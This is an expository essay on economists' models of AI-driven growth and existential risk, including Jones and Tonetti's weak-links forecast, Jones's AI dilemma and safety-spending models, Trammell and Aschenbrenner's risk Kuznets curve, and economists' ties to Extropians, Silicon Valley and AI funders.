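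Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would hardly have mattered, and at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. In industries where they assumed that automation stopped in 1987 instead, the lost share of TFP growth ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

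This striking estimate is fragile. With an elasticity of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that productivity had fallen. If machines actually took over tasks at half the rate that Deep Research reported, their advantage over people shrinks from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the loss in that case. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned readers that relying on ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their own results. It is easier to believe the qualitative conclusion that better machines raise growth for long only if they also spread to new tasks.

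### Slow growth until 2075, or infinite income by 2060

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than people. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and output grows faster.

In the first version, "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines improve as they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth doesn't explode in either version.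 It eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

Growth explodes when a measure of feedback, Φ, is above one. Roughly,

Φ = (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth

Φ is (0.5% + 2.4%)/3%, or about one, for American business and about two for the computer industry. The more exact figure for American business is 0.95. At that value, with population growing by 1% a year, growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would approach 9%. In the January draft, the corresponding calibration was above the threshold for an explosion, yet output in 2060 was only 19% higher than with constant growth. The model's long-run outcome therefore depends on small differences in the inputs, but the slow start in this version does not.

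Jones (2026) showed newer simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford on 1 May. The slow version had hardly changed. The fast one, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reached 13% growth by 2040, with incomes that year 3.2 times the old trend, compared with 2.4 times in the earlier simulations. The fast version already overstates growth, because in the March paper it started at 4.2% in about 2020, and American output has grown much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti consider the two versions extremes and expect something in between.

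### Is the dispute about economics or about AI?

In March 2026 the economist Dominic Coey replied to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026). He calls the historical part of the draft very reasonable but complains that "there is nothing particularly 'AI' about the model". The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines together. Coey argues that companies would instead direct research at whichever bottleneck was most expensive, and that AI research would speed up AI research in particular.

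The objection about bottlenecks is weaker than it sounds, because companies have always had an incentive to direct research at bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation should already reflect it. The objection does matter if AI makes research easier to direct, which Coey thinks is likely. The lack of a separate AI sector is a more serious gap, which Davidson and colleagues' model fills. Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from decades of human research will still hold when machines do much of it. This is the Lucas critique again, and it applies to optimistic models too, since their high estimates of the returns to software research also come from a period when people did the research.

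Peter McCluskey accepts the model but disputes its inputs. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, he predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti name some jobs that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs are necessary for growth. He thinks robots now need mainly ordinary hardware engineering, more data and more computing power. He also thinks the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to their different expectations of when general-purpose robots will arrive.

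For these two, the dispute is mostly about AI. McCluskey's date for robots looks optimistic, because producing and installing enough of them to do most physical work would take years even if the design were finished. But he is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not show a recent change in how generally machines can learn.

Economists' doubts about explosive growth can't be only doubts about AI progress, at least for the profession as a whole. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected growth of just 3.5% a year in 2050 even in the fastest scenario for AI. Jones and Tonetti's model only partly supports that forecast. In the model, growth stays low in a highly automated economy if some essential tasks permanently need people, but it explodes if machines eventually take over those tasks too. Economists who accept the fastest scenario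 and still expect 3.5% must therefore believe that some essential tasks will always need people, or that obstacles outside the model, such as regulation and slow adoption, will limit growth.

### Two laboratories, two answers

Until 2026, nobody outside the AI companies could say much about whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR (November 2026) used internal data to estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly with AI's help. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was more cautious in an amended securities filing that month, which said the company had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

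A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, soon described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, according to "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026).

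Google's figures fit the weak-links view: writing code became much easier, people became the bottleneck, and overall progress changed little. Anthropic's doubling fits the feedback models better, though METR measured it on well-specified tasks, which are probably the easiest for AI to improve at. The two companies also measured different things, so both reports could be accurate.

The next year or two should help to distinguish a one-off doubling in the pace of AI progress from an explosion. Suppose that r for software is 1, and that the computing power needed for a given AI ability normally halves every year. If AI's help doubles research effort just once, progress is twice as fast at first. But problems then get harder sooner, so progress is only 33% faster than normal after one year and 14% faster after two. If Anthropic's models are still improving at double the old rate in late 2028,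 research effort must have kept growing unusually fast, either because AI's contribution increased or because the company spent much more.

We can't infer much from either report about the growth of the whole economy, where physical work is a much larger obstacle than in a software laboratory. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones concludes from this difference that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Raising growth greatly requires improving nearly every link, whereas someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

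## Economists on how much existential risk to accept

If the same AI could make everyone rich or kill everyone, a society has to decide how much danger to accept for growth. Economists weigh similar trade-offs in road safety and air pollution. A few had applied this approach to disasters that could end civilisation before any of them put AI risk into a growth model.

### The economics of catastrophe

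Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, considered in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) a particle accelerator on Long Island that, on some theories, had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. He valued the human race at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of destruction each year had an expected cost of $60 million a year. He thought society should weigh that cost against the value of the physics.

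Martin Weitzman of Harvard published his "dismal theorem" in 2009, in his work on climate change. It shows that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite if the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption does ten times as much harm but is only five times less likely. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. Taken literally, this means society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk. Nordhaus objected that the infinity comes from assuming welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad.

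In 2015 Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck pointed out that a society facing several catastrophes can't judge each of them separately. Ten programmes that each cost 10% of consumption might all be worthwhile individually, but together they would take 65% of it. They treated catastrophes as percentage cuts in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that a rich society in that setting gives up the same fraction of its income for safety as a poor one. Extinction is different, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to income as people get richer.

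### How long to run a dangerous machine

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by g a year but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses how long to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by, say, 10% in every future year. It also brings, say, a 1% chance of losing all those years. Society should therefore continue until

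value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ

American regulators value a typical life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If annual growth with AI (g) is 10% and the annual existential risk (δ) is 1%, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

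How soon this happens depends on θ, the measure of curvature in the interest-rate formula that Chow and colleagues used, which economists call relative risk aversion in this setting. If θ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if θ is 3, it adds a quarter as much. At these higher values, extra consumption quickly becomes less important than staying alive.

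| θ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, the ratio g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, whatever θ is. Jones says his values for δ are "completely made up", so the model is useful for showing how sensitive the answer is to them.

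### One gamble

The role of θ is easier to see in a one-off choice. Suppose an AI will either kill everyone immediately or raise consumption tenfold for ever, and that without it consumption would stay the same. Let c be consumption relative to today, and let death have a value of zero. These formulas all give today's life a value of six:

- θ = 1: welfare = 6 + ln c
- θ = 2: welfare = 7 − 1/c
- θ = 3: welfare = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

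The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times the new welfare is more than six. With θ at 1, a tenfold rise lifts welfare to 8.3, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk for 10 times the consumption | For 1,000 times | For infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

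When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. At a θ of 3, wealth can raise welfare from 6 to at most 6.5, so no amount of wealth justifies an 8% risk. Jones finds the logarithmic result for infinite consumption unappealing, and much of economics uses values of θ above 1. But the values in common use still imply a wide range of limits on acceptable risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate, and at that value the limit is 25%.

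These figures are too high for a society that would get richer anyway. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and people discount the future. An AI that raises growth to 10% then justifies a one-off risk of 4.9% if θ is 2, and 1.9% if θ is 3.

### Longer lives

Jones's conclusion changes if AI also helps people live longer. He considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

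| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. With a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, the future is worth 50 years of today's welfare. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the future is worth 67 years. A person would therefore accept a 25% existential risk for the longer life, even with no increase in consumption.

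This is a good argument that medicine could matter more than growth, but the comparison is biased towards the gamble because it assumes that people would never learn to live longer without this AI. If society could get the same treatments later from a safer system, the gamble would only bring them forward. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 25% to 5%. At a death rate of 1% a year, about 86% of the people alive today would survive both the wait and the gamble, compared with 75% if the gamble were taken immediately. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Tom Houlden added the option of a pause in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, and in August 2025 corrected the code, which had missed cases where pausing was best.

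### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) then asked how much society should spend on reducing the risk if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway. He first thought the question was too open-ended for economics, but then found a benchmark in Covid-19. He notes that Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. He grants that 4% may not have been the right amount.

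His main argument uses the value of life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the money eliminated the risk entirely.

The formal model allows for spending that is less effective. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The main case also assumes that people care only about their own lives. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives figures from 5.9% to 29.5%, the highest of which also counts the welfare of one future generation. Across 10 million simulations with random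 assumptions, the average was 8.1%. About a third of the simulations gave zero, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective.

These percentages look too high on the paper's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. The equations in the March 2025 draft seem to weigh the benefit against one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years count, the best amount in the main case is zero. It rises to about 5% of GDP a year with the paper's allowance for a future generation, or about 8% if the initial risk is 5% instead of 1%. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

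In slides from February 2026, Jones made a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He wrote that it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, or a third of 1% of American GDP. Over ten years that would cost about $3,000 per American, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. The first safety research may well achieve that if the field is neglected, as Jones thinks it is. He told Stanford's business school that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). But nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk, and the right amount to spend depends on that at least as much as on the value of life.

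### Could faster growth be safer?

Jones models a world in which AI is the only danger, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider one that is already dangerous. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses carry some risk every year they exist, so a society that stopped developing would live with that risk forever. At 0.1% a year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and extinction would eventually be certain.

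Faster technological progress can therefore reduce the total risk of extinction. If a dangerous stage of technology carries a risk of 0.2% a year, a society that takes 100 years to pass through it faces a total risk of 18%, compared with about 10% if it takes 50 years. Speed only helps if later stages are safer, since otherwise extinction is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safer stages. They imagine a planner who gives up consumption for safety as long as the added safety is worth more. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies for the income. As they get richer, another 1% of consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The annual risk first rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist who described a similar pattern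 in inequality. Models in which richer societies put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The result again depends on θ. In the long run, the annual risk is proportional to consumption raised to the power 1 − θ. If θ is 2, the risk halves each time consumption doubles, so the total risk over all future time is finite and civilisation may survive. If θ is 1 or less, the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and extinction is eventually certain.

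Even in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the benefit of speeding up technology is small. They set today's risk at about 0.1% a year, which gives civilisation a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, and a serious policy mistake could easily reduce it by more than that.

The argument is also weaker for dangers that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, while never doing them avoids it. If rushing makes experiments much more dangerous, it increases the total risk. Building the first superintelligent AI probably poses this kind of danger. Safety methods may also take time to develop, however fast other research moves. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective measures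 improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone in 2020, and it drew two main objections. According to a forum summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the most worrying risks come from technology rather than consumption. The later version addresses this objection by making risk depend on technology. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The later version doesn't address this, since it assumes a single planner who chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and say that the result is not an argument against regulating risky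 technologies.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest, has also studied what to do if AI turns out to be powerful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. Their example is schools that can't stop students using language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

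In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes twenty years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance slightly, to about 8% after twenty years and about 3% after forty. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the sectors where misuse would do least harm, and add the others as it becomes more confident.

A better technology can justify slower adoption. If output grows by 2.6% a year under the new technology, full adoption should take about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. This result holds only when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. When the harm would be small, faster growth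 justifies faster adoption.

Companies will usually adopt the technology too early because they ignore much of the harm to others. A tax could slow them down, but a uniform tax won't make sectors adopt in the right order if the most profitable uses are also the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record. Joshua Gans argues instead that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restrictions. His argument can't apply to extinction, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

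The case for patience assumes that people learn about the danger just by waiting. If they learn mainly by using the technology, some early experiments are worthwhile. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate (4% in the example), so it can't describe a takeoff. It fits the slow scenario in which weak links hold AI back.

That scenario isn't necessarily safe, given Jones's point that weak links delay AI's benefits but not necessarily its dangers. Under his earlier rule, slower growth also justifies less risk. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, growth of 10% a year justifies an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7%, whereas an extra half a percentage point of growth justifies only 0.08%.

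### Borrowed probabilities

None of these models estimates the chance that AI kills everyone. Economists take that number from surveys or choose it for illustration, and forecasters disagree widely about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters put it at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%. Under Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth without longer lives, the superforecasters' figure is acceptable whether θ is 2 or 3, while the experts' figure is acceptable at 2 but too high at 3.

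The usual defence of these models is that economists can use them to calculate the highest existential risk a society should accept, given its values. This is useful because it shows which disagreements matter. But economists still rely on AI researchers and forecasters for the most important number, the actual risk, so economics offers little independent evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### People who don't exist yet

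Jones's spending model gives no weight to future generations in its main case. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, defend this choice for governments. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, while an argument based on all possible future people would require extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept. This is a good reason to leave future people out of a government's budget calculation, but it doesn't show that their loss is unimportant when deciding whether to take the gamble.

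*The A.I. Dilemma* does include future people, with strange results. If society discounts the future less and θ is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05% and the future with AI then counts eleven times as much as the future without it. The 91% reflects the choice of numbers more than any insight about AI. Jones admits that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

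### One planner, many companies

A model with one representative person also leaves out disagreement between rich and poor. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their consumption, and would accept an annual risk of 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Poor people therefore have more to gain from taking the risk, but only if they share in the growth. In models where machines push wages down, a worker without capital would bear the full risk and could end up poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that redistribution could solve this in principle, but a society would have to agree on it before taking the risk.

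The most serious omission is competition. In the same Stanford interview, Jones described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to continue no matter what it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it keeps going too. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the Kuznets curve can also fail if people don't coordinate. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

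Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees trains a model that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $50 million for its own staff and about $3.4 trillion for all Americans. No company could pay a tax that large, so the tax would amount to a ban.

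## Ties to the Extropians, Silicon Valley and AI funders

Economists who model extinction take its probability from AI researchers and forecasters, and some have also shared mailing lists, employers or donors with people who expect a takeoff. Such contact is easy to document, but its influence is harder to show because that requires finding something in an economist's work that would probably have been different without the contact. Hanson had more contact than any other economist discussed here and has written openly about it.

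### Hanson's nine years in Silicon Valley

Hanson studied physics at the University of California, Irvine, and then physics and the philosophy of science in Chicago. He was then "seduced to Silicon Valley", he writes in an autobiographical note that the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle reprinted as *Robin Hanson*. He worked at Lockheed's AI centre from 1984 to 1989 and then at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Robin D. Hanson*. At NASA he worked on Bayesian statistics with the group behind AutoClass, a program that sorted data into categories without needing the categories or their number specified in advance. At night he studied on his own at Stanford and spent time with the "libertarian web pioneers and futurists" around the hypertext company Xanadu.

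At Xanadu, he tried out idea futures, his early name for prediction markets. Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* describes how he set up a paper market on the wall of the company's common room after the cold fusion controversy of April 1989. Eighteen people bet on whether a small fusion device would produce net power by the start of 1991, and by May 1990 the price had fallen to 7%. The next market asked whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. It opened at around 70%, but Xanadu lost the support of its owner, Autodesk, in 1992 and had not delivered the product when Deng died.

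One failure doesn't discredit a 70% forecast, but a former employee commented under Hanson's account that the active traders were all software developers and knew little about what was happening at Autodesk. The market is a small example of why agreement within a single circle should be given less weight than it seems to deserve.

Hanson's 1990 paper on gambling and science lists him as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation that promotes nanotechnology, and gives a NASA email address. According to his publication list, the Extropians' magazine, *Extropy*, printed "Idea Futures" in 1992 as a shortened version of a text from March 1989. He joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1991, so he cannot have got the idea there, though the mailing list gave him an early audience for it.

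He explains on his home page that he left the Valley because he wasn't getting very far without "contacts or credentials", so he went back to school, at Caltech, to get them. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he used to invent social institutions in his spare time, such as new kinds of contract for medical care, and saw that he could treat many such topics as economics. On this account, he chose economics partly to gain standing. As a physicist he at first respected only economists' experiments, but he was soon persuaded that their theory was "full of insight".

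### From *Extropy* to a growth model

The conclusion that machine workers would push wages down appeared in *Extropy* four years before the growth model. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a contract lawyer whose brain runs on a computer and who agrees to be copied whenever a copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If even a few lawyers accept these terms and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the world's contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

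In the acknowledgements, Hanson named Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Extropian leader Max More and the programmers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, and wrote that many of the discussions behind the article took place on the Extropians' list. This is strong evidence of their influence on the article. But he also cited work on Malthusian population growth from the *American Economic Review*, and he started from the assumption that human-level AI would be very hard to program, a view he had formed during nine years of AI research. His job in Silicon Valley therefore seems to have made him more sceptical of sudden progress in AI, and he kept that scepticism in his debate with Yudkowsky.

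When Hanson announced the growth model to the list in 1998, he wrote that he had "finally" done some formal analysis of the subject. He signed the message as a health policy scholar. A health charity paid for his two-year fellowship at Berkeley, so his funding is very unlikely to be the reason he wrote about machine intelligence.

The Extropians had little influence on Hanson's growth forecast, but a good deal on his choice of subject and his expectation about wages. The forecast comes from a formula that depends on textbook growth theory and applies to any machine that can replace a worker, so it still gives growth of 45% a year if uploads, the Extropian contribution, are removed. Hanson had reached his conclusion about wages before he built the model, so the model is more a check on an Extropian idea than a separate discovery of it. The check was still worth doing because the equations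 could have given a different result.

In 1999 Hanson wrote on his home page that he enjoyed the Extropians' mailing list but didn't "sign onto any 'ism'". He still shared some of the movement's most distinctive hopes. He wrote on the same page that he was a customer of Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, and that he put his chance of living for thousands of subjective years at more than 5%.

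### George Mason and Oxford

Hanson joined George Mason University, near Washington, in 1999. He writes that he found the wide-ranging conversation he had missed since Xanadu, especially with Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, but that his colleagues lacked "a can-do engineering spirit and gee-whiz techie gossip". They also criticised him, as Caplan did over *The Age of Em*. Hanson kept his old ties. Hanson (2000) was still debating the cost of uploads on the Extropians' list from his George Mason address, and Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* lists two talks at its 2026 meeting in Puerto Rico.

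In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, and about the same time he became a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a post he held until the institute closed in 2024. According to the blog's welcome page, the institute had "brought" the forum to its readers, but neither it nor the university endorsed the contributors' views. A notice from November 2006, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), names Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky among those behind the blog. Although the sponsor was in Oxford, the discussion continued among some of the same people. Finney, for example, had commented on drafts of the upload article twelve years earlier.

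Hanson also influenced this community. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, he and Yudkowsky wrote most of the early posts, and in early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a sister blog, Less Wrong, which became the centre of the rationalist movement. One of that movement's best-known writers said in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone. When rationalists repeat Hanson's arguments about growth, their agreement is partly a result of his influence, so it isn't independent support for him.

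### Cowen and Thiel

The theory of stagnation also has a Silicon Valley connection, though it seems like the opposite of Silicon Valley optimism. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014), Thiel had argued since about 2008 that progress outside computing and communications was disappointing. Cowen dedicated his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* to Thiel, as Dourado points out in *The Great Stagnation, a Straussian reading*. Dourado also suggests that the book hides a call for anarchist revolution, which is harder to take seriously.

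The dedication shows that Cowen felt indebted to Thiel, but not for what. Most of the book's evidence comes from public statistics on incomes and productivity. Robert Gordon had argued as early as 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the past, so economists could reach this view without Thiel. Thiel's main contribution may have been to persuade Cowen that the subject deserved a book.

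Technology investors and founders then helped make Cowen famous. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told him in Conversations with Tyler's *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler* that it was mainly the book that got him noticed in Silicon Valley. Westpac's *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Thiel have backed his grant programmes. Those programmes began years after the book, so the money cannot have shaped its argument, but it may give Cowen a reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

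Thiel was also an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so he both supported a group that expected an intelligence explosion and inspired an economist who was writing about stagnation. Silicon Valley culture includes more than one forecast, so anyone who attributes an economist's forecast to it needs to specify which one they mean.

### Sponsors and guests in Toronto

In *Introduction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb list four supporters of the 2017 conference on AI: the Creative Destruction Lab at the University of Toronto, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the Sloan Foundation and the NBER's own programme on digitisation. The Sloan Foundation's wealth comes from General Motors, and the Canadian institute had long supported work on neural networks. The Creative Destruction Lab, which Agrawal founded, helps technology start-ups, so the organisers had an interest in AI's commercial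 success, though in Toronto's technology industry more than in California's.

The NBER programme lists a lunch talk by Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist whose firm invested in OpenAI two years later. Hal Varian of Google gave a paper with Carl Shapiro on machine learning and competition, and Matt Taddy of Amazon discussed one on market design. Three AI researchers who split their time between universities and Google, Facebook or Apple answered questions at dinner.

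None of them was on the programme for the session on explosive growth, where Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia was the discussant. In their invitation, the organisers asked thirty leading economists to plan research on AI for the next twenty years, and compared the moment to 1995, just before the internet transformed business. The comparison implies that AI will resemble an important but ordinary technology. Agrawal and colleagues also write that no chapter focused on superintelligent machines. If the companies' presence influenced the agenda, it more likely drew attention to markets and prediction than to a takeoff.

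### Futurists in the references

Nordhaus cites Moravec and Ray Kurzweil for the trend in computing power, Bostrom for the definition of superintelligence and I. J. Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion. He warns economists that this part of his paper is "likely to resemble science fiction", and then turns to production functions. He also traces the word "singularity" to a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and the mathematician John von Neumann, neither of whom had anything to do with Silicon Valley culture. Ulam described the conversation in 1958.

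Aghion, Jones and Jones used Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in much the same way, as the source of a claim to examine. The two papers might not exist if futurists had not made the claim so loudly, but neither takes a growth rate from them, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson's 1998 paper relied on a futurist slightly more. It cites Moravec for the observation that computers as powerful as the brain should become cheap around 2025, and notes the coincidence with Hanson's own growth projection, though the 45% figure does not depend on it.

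Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, in a journal formerly called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Charles Jones and the other economists who model the danger from AI have adopted the term and forecasters' probabilities, but they value lives using methods from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Who has paid since 2020

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded much of the recent work on explosive growth. It mostly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. David Roodman and Tom Davidson wrote their reports while on its staff. It has also given grants to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where Philip Trammell worked when he and Anton Korinek first published their survey in 2020.

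Trammell and Korinek hoped their survey would help economists understand the possibilities that worry "singularitarians" and teach singularitarians economists' tools. They note that a 2013 survey of singularity models mostly left out how AI would fit into standard economic models. Their survey filled that gap, so some of its questions came from futurists, though its equations came from academic journals.

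Trammell has since moved to Stanford, where he is a postdoctoral researcher working with Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Brynjolfsson's chair is named after Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang and his wife, Akiko Yamazaki. But an economist's location is a poor guide to their conclusions, since Jones, also at Stanford, makes one of the most detailed cases for slow change.

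Several economists have also worked for or advised AI companies. Lawrence Summers sat on OpenAI's board from November 2023 until he resigned in November 2025. Cowen and Korinek joined an economic advisory council that Anthropic set up in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI after writing the first version of his paper on existential risk, and later started an investment fund that bets on AI. These ties came too late to explain earlier work by the same people, such as Korinek's 2017 paper with Joseph Stiglitz, but they are relevant when judging anything more recent, because an AI company gains if investors believe that its products will transform the economy.

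### A grant to a sceptic

The best-documented case of a funder's influence is again Hanson's. In May 2015 he sent the Future of Life Institute a proposal to study a world in which AI arrives as ordinary software steadily accumulates, with no single group in control. In April 2016, Open Philanthropy interviewed him about why he doubted a sudden takeoff. In June it recommended a three-year grant for the same project. The grant eventually came to $277,435.

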